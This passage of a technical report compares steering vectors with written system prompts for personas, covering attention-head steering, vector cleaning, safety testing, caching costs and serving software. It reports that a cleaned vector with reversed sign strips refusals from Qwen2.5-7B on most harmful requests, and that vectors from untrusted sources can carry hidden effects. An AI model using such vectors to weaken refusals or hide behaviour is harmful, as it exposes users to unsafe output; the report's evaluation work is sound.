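The proposed remedy is to steer only the attention heads responsible for persona. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately and add their results to the residual stream. The stream also carries other information from earlier layers, such as facts and grammar, so a vector built from it may pick up irrelevant material. To find the persona heads, the researchers computed a persona vector for each head and took its dot product with the vector for the whole attention layer. In each model, three heads stood out for all six personas. Qwen's three are in layer 20 and Llama's are in layer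 14.

A written persona prompt also seems to work through these heads. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B such a prompt and switched off the highest-scoring heads in a few layers, starting with these three, the persona largely disappeared while coherence stayed stable. Switching off random heads had no such effect.

The next table gives the average trait score that each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100.

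| Where the vector acts | Humour, Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream, after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the attention layer | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Steering three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The successes included humour, and the three exceptions on Llama were the attempts to strengthen evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In every test that strengthened a trait, the model also had a system prompt asking for the opposite, so an operator who steers with an empty context might get different scores.

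The method may be harder to use on bigger models, because heads of this kind appeared in several layers instead of one in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The tests of side effects covered knowledge, fluency and instruction following, so they don't show whether steering three heads also preserves refusals.

### The small part of a vector that does most of the damage

Another approach keeps the vector in the residual stream and removes its most disruptive components. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, look for directions in which a tiny change to the vector causes a large change in behaviour. They define a loss L that is low when the steered model begins its answer with a suitable word. For a small change d to the vector, the loss changes by about

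g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the slope and H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. Directions with high curvature are "sharp". Suppose a change has length 1, with 4% of its squared length in a sharp direction of curvature 100 and the rest in directions of curvature 1. The sharp part contributes ½ · 100 · 0.04 = 2 to the second term, and the other 96% contributes only 0.48.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the 15 sharpest directions made up 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length. Subtracting them barely changed where the vector pointed, but on Llama it cut the difference between the steered and unsteered models' next-word probabilities to between a quarter and a third of its original size.

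Azizi and colleagues built a vector meant to make the models refuse more harmful requests, but it made them refuse fewer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of them without steering and 36% to 44% with the vector, depending on the layer. After the correction, it refused 88% to 98%. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 62% to between 24% and 52% with the vector, then rose to 74% or more after the correction. Each figure is based on 50 answers, classified mainly by searching for typical refusal phrases. That search can miscount. For example, it put Mistral's normal refusal rate at 12%, while a language-model judge put it at 52%.

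A cleaned vector is more effective but not necessarily safer. When Azizi and colleagues reversed the sign to weaken refusals, the cleaned vector also did that better. Qwen2.5-7B gave something other than a refusal to 80% of harmful requests, compared with 68% with the original vector. If a persona vector overlaps with the refusal direction outside the sharp components, cleaning could leave that overlap in place. But cleaning takes less than two minutes per layer on one graphics card and adds no computation to each answer.

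### Checks before replacing a prompt

An operator can make the missing comparison by giving the same model the same harmful requests with no instruction, with the written prompt, and with the vector at the layer and coefficient planned for deployment. The persona or format should be about equally strong under the prompt and the vector, since a weak vector could look safe only because it has little effect. The test should include attacks as well as plain requests, because the largest effects on the bigger Qwen models appeared only under attack. It also needs many requests, because a model that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

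One safety benchmark isn't enough to judge a persona vector's side effects, because results can differ between benchmarks. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a different use of persona vectors, in which they are added during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. As the sycophancy vector's strength increased on Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 48% on one benchmark, fell from 67% to 61% on a second and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Within each series of tests on the paper's three models, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence held steady, so neither measure would have revealed the changes in safety.

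The operator should also count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the written prompt has its own refusal rules, the operator should test each one separately. To measure coherence, the operator should score long answers and whole conversations, with the vector at the strength users will encounter.

A vector from an untrusted source deserves particular suspicion. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a vector can carry hidden effects while the advertised behaviour looks normal.

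Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. Cleaning a vector is such a change, and it also requires a new fidelity check because it can weaken the intended effect. On Qwen2.5-14B, Li and Kasneci's correction reduced that effect by about a quarter when the vector was strengthening a behaviour, which is how an operator would normally use a persona vector.

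## Context, computing cost and maintenance

A vector frees the context that the system prompt would have filled. How much this helps depends mostly on the model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once.

### How much context a vector frees

Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model. According to its *System prompts*, the company uses this version in some chats with web search turned off. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has about 27,000 characters, or roughly 6,800 tokens at four characters per token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens of input. The table shows how much of each of three context windows this prompt and two shorter ones would fill.

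| Prompt | Tokens | Llama-2-7B (4,096) | Llama-3.1-8B (131,072) | Claude Opus 5 (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical RoleLLM character | 337 | 8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Stoic, from the SysVec tests | 996 | 24% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6,800 | does not fit | 5% | 0.7% |

Freeing a quarter of the context window helps on Llama-2-7B, but on Opus 5 even the longest of these prompts takes up less than 1%. The versions for chats with web search, which Anthropic doesn't publish, may be longer, but even a prompt ten times as long would leave 93% of the window free.

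A vector probably couldn't replace the whole Opus 5 prompt. Much of the prompt is facts and conditional rules, such as the names of current models and what to do when someone asks about a child's dose of medicine. The section on tone and formatting, which is closest to the personas in the steering experiments, is about a tenth of the prompt, so replacing it alone would free around 700 tokens. Software also inserts the current date and time into the prompt, which a vector trained in advance can't contain.

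### What a cached prompt costs

Prefix caching already removes most of the cost of sending the same prompt with every request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, but only $0.20 per million for input that the server reads from its cache. Output costs $20 per million tokens. Suppose a request has a 6,800-token system prompt, a 200-token question and a 500-token answer. The costs in cents are:

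| | System prompt | Question | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt not cached | 2.72 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 3.80 |
| Prompt cached | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| No prompt | 0 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Removing the prompt would cut the bill by 72% if the server didn't cache it, but by only 11% if it did. Companies set prices for many reasons, so these figures only roughly indicate the cost of computing. Anthropic says that the response is identical with or without caching.

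Caching works less well for short or rarely used prompts. Opus 5.5 doesn't cache anything shorter than 512 tokens, so a 337-token character prompt would cost 0.13 cents at full price, almost as much as the cached 6,800-token prompt. It can be cached once the conversation takes the total past 512 tokens. By default, a cache entry expires after five minutes without use, and writing a new one costs 25% more than ordinary input. An assistant that gets one question every ten minutes would therefore cost more with the default cache than without it. A one-hour cache, which costs twice the normal input price to write, would solve this. A vector would save the most per query on assistants that people use less than once an hour, but those savings would also take the longest to cover the cost of training it.

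The cache takes up memory too. Llama-3-8B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 8 heads in each of 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to

2 · 128 · 8 · 32 · 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The cached copy of the 996-token Stoic prompt takes up about 131 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for a system vector. However, users of the same assistant share one cached copy. A server that runs short of memory can also delete that copy and rebuild it when needed from the prompt's text, which is only about 4 kilobytes.

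### SysVec's timings

*You Can't Steal Nothing* reports much larger savings. Cao and colleagues timed Llama-3-8B on Nvidia H100 hardware with the written prompt and with the system vector. In one test, they stopped the model after one output token, so it spent nearly all the time processing the input. In the other, they let it write answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Times are in seconds per query, with the written prompt first and the vector second.

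| Prompt | Tokens | One output token | Full answer | Queries to break even, full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 261 | 0.053 → 0.016 | 1.946 → 1.461 | 3,207 |
| Advisor | 286 | 0.054 → 0.015 | 4.573 → 2.566 | 848 |
| D&D | 403 | 0.083 → 0.015 | 1.730 → 1.176 | 2,781 |
| ML | 465 | 0.082 → 0.015 | 2.890 → 2.233 | 2,520 |
| Stoic | 996 | 0.106 → 0.015 | 5.166 → 2.784 | 716 |

The last column divides the training time by the time that the vector saves on each query. Training the Stoic vector took 1,705 seconds, so

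1,705 / (5.166 − 2.784) = 1,705 / 2.382 ≈ 716 queries

With only one output token per query, the vector saves 0.091 seconds each time and takes about 18,700 queries to break even. Cao and colleagues call this the worst case and treat full answers as the normal case.

### Why full answers were so much faster

Processing the prompt accounts for only 0.091 of the 2.382 seconds saved on a full Stoic answer. The other 2.291 seconds were saved while the model was writing, when its only extra work under the written prompt is to attend to 996 more tokens. In each layer, attention multiplies and adds 4,096 numbers per prompt token to compare queries with keys, and the same again to average the values. That makes four operations per number:

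4 · 996 · 4,096 · 32 layers ≈ 0.52 billion operations

A model with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion, to produce one token. Attending to the prompt adds 0.52 billion operations per output token, or roughly 3%. The Stoic answer took 2.77 seconds to write with the vector, so attending to the prompt should have added about 0.09 seconds, far less than the measured 2.291 seconds.

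The results for the other prompts also suggest that something other than attention to the prompt affected the timings. Attention to a longer prompt should slow writing more, but the 286-token Advisor prompt increased writing time by 77% and the 465-token ML prompt by 27%.

A difference in answer length could explain both results. For that to be true, the Stoic answers would have to be about 1.8 times as long with the written prompt as with the vector. Cao and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess, but a vector could plausibly shorten answers. If it didn't carry over the Advisor prompt's rule about offering three alternatives, for example, the answers would be shorter, and the time saved would come from following the prompt less closely. An operator who wants shorter answers can ask for them in a written prompt.

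Batching is another possible cause. A server that answers many requests together reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, but it may read the cached prompt separately for each request. With 64 requests, the server would read 8.4 gigabytes for the Stoic prompt on top of about 16 gigabytes of weights, which could slow writing considerably. Cao and colleagues don't give the batch size for their timings. But batching alone wouldn't explain why the shorter Advisor prompt slowed writing more than the ML prompt.

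If answers were equally long and time rose in proportion to the amount of arithmetic, the Stoic vector would save about 0.18 seconds per query compared with a prompt that the server processes afresh each time, and would break even after roughly 9,400 queries. Compared with a cached prompt, it would save about 0.09 seconds per query and break even after around 19,000. Cao and colleagues correctly argue from theory that a vector also beats a cached prompt, but they didn't measure by how much.

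The reported training time probably also leaves out the time needed to generate the training answers. SysVec needs 800 answers written under the prompt, which would take 4,133 seconds at 5.166 seconds each. Including them would more than triple the time needed to make the vector, and therefore the number of queries needed to recover that time. The plain answers would add more, although software that generates many answers at once could reduce the total. A popular assistant would still reach the required number of queries quickly, but most custom assistants probably never would.

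### The prompt's share of a long conversation

Stanford NLP's estimates suggest the opposite. The second column below gives them for a 400-token prompt on a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The third column repeats the calculation for Llama-3-8B with all its attention heads.

| Total context | Stanford's estimate | Counting every head |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 1.56% | 1.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.24% | 1.2% |
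| 16,384 tokens | 0.06% | 0.9% |

Stanford's estimates are too low for long contexts. They don't match the formula printed above them, which gives about 0.11% at every length. That formula also counts only one head of 64 numbers, while a model of this size typically has 32 heads of 128. One sentence in the post gives a much lower figure, 0.001% at about 16,000 tokens. But even with every head included, the prompt adds only about 1% to the computation, so the overall conclusion holds. The prompt takes up a somewhat larger share of memory, 2.4% for 400 tokens out of 16,384.

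Adding a vector takes even less computation, since the software adds just 4,096 numbers per token at one layer. But when the alternative accounts for only around 1% of the computation, switching to a vector saves little. Stanford NLP also points out that vectors mean more files to manage and extra work to integrate with other software.

### Editing the instruction

An operator can change a written prompt in seconds, but any change to a system vector requires further training. To shorten that training, Cao and colleagues start from the old vector instead of a random one. They treat answers under the new prompt as preferred and answers under the old prompt as rejected, so training concentrates on what the edit changed.

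In a test on Llama-3-8B, random sentences making up about 20% of the Stoic prompt were removed, and a vector was trained on the rest. The sentences were then restored and the vector was updated. Over ten attempts, the update took an average of 914 seconds, 46% less than training from scratch. The vector saves 0.09 seconds per query over a cached prompt, so it would take about 10,000 queries to make up for the time spent on each update.

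Prompts change often enough for this to matter. Anthropic's two latest published versions of the Opus 5 prompt are ten days apart. Among other changes, the newer one replaces Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 in the list of available models, including the exact name that developers type into their programs. The model would answer almost any ordinary question the same way under both versions, so the training pairs would contain almost no information about the edit. The operator would have to write questions about that fact and then check that the model had learned the new name. The Stoic experiment only added sentences, so it doesn't show how easily a vector can be retrained to remove an old rule.

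An operator who needs a quick change can instead keep the vector and add the new instruction as text. When Cao and colleagues added a request to answer in French, Llama-3-8B complied 92.5% of the time with the written Stoic prompt and 91.0% of the time with the vector. If they used their usual 200 test questions, the difference is three answers. But answering in French doesn't conflict with the Stoic prompt, so a correction that contradicts the vector might work less well. The added text can also leak. Cao and colleagues accept that written prompts are still more convenient and flexible.

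Text also makes it easier to see what has changed. Comparing two system vectors would show only that thousands of numbers had changed. The developer Simon Willison (2026) compared Claude's system prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 using git, a program that shows the differences between versions of a file, and could pick out individual changes, such as a new name for the developer platform and the addition of a web-browsing agent.

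### Moving to a new model

A vector works only with the model it was made for. A Llama-3-8B vector has 4,096 numbers, so it can't be added to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, which have 3,584. Two versions of one model may have hidden states of the same length but use them differently, as the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B seemed to in the patch-vector experiments. Operators should therefore expect to train a new vector and repeat the fidelity and safety tests after every model update.

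For a single assistant, this means another half hour of training. A company with 1,000 assistants would need about 450 hours on one H100 for each update, at the speed Cao and colleagues report for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and longer for larger models. Difference-of-means vectors don't need gradient training, but they still need new sample answers and a new search for the best layer and strength.

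Written prompts may also need changes for a new model, but the old text will usually work well enough to serve as a starting point.

### Software that can apply vectors

An operator needs both access to the model's internals and serving software that can change hidden states during the computation. vLLM, a major open-source program for serving models, limited access to these states in the version described in *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, March 2026). Ko and Chen, of IBM Research, wrote a plug-in to provide that access, and the project's page, *vLLM Hook*, lists activation steering among its functions.

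*EasySteer* (2025) presents a steering framework built on vLLM, with ready-made vectors for eight application areas. The paper reports that the framework runs 5.5 to 11.4 times faster than existing steering frameworks. This suggests that slow research code is no longer a major obstacle, but the comparison doesn't show whether a vector is faster than a cached prompt.

Serving several assistants from one model creates another problem because vLLM processes tokens from many requests together. If one user is talking to a pirate and another to a statistics teacher, the software must add the pirate vector only to the first user's tokens. *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, accepts a separate vector with each request and tracks which tokens it applies to. According to the package page, *vllm-lens*, requests can carry vectors over HTTP, so the operator's program can run on a different machine from the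 model. The operator would have to stop users from supplying their own vectors.

Steering also complicates prefix caching. When a vector acts on the user's tokens, the keys and values in later layers depend on that vector. A cache that matches entries only by their text could then reuse the pirate persona's keys and values for the statistics teacher. To prevent this, the cache would also have to match the vector, layer and coefficient.

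Training the vector's effect into the model's weights removes the need to change hidden states during serving. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, a personal blog post, reports a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B with the vector for evil. A rank-32 LoRA scored 89.1 out of 100 for the trait, compared with 93.9 for the vector, and coherence was nearly the same. The exact figures deserve caution because the post describes a weekend project and gives the vector the same score for trait and coherence, to three decimal places. The LoRA is also larger, with 16.8 million numbers (about 34 megabytes) compared with the vector's 3,584 (about 7 kilobytes). An operator could deploy the LoRA on a service that accepts custom ones, but would still need a copy of the model that they could steer during training.
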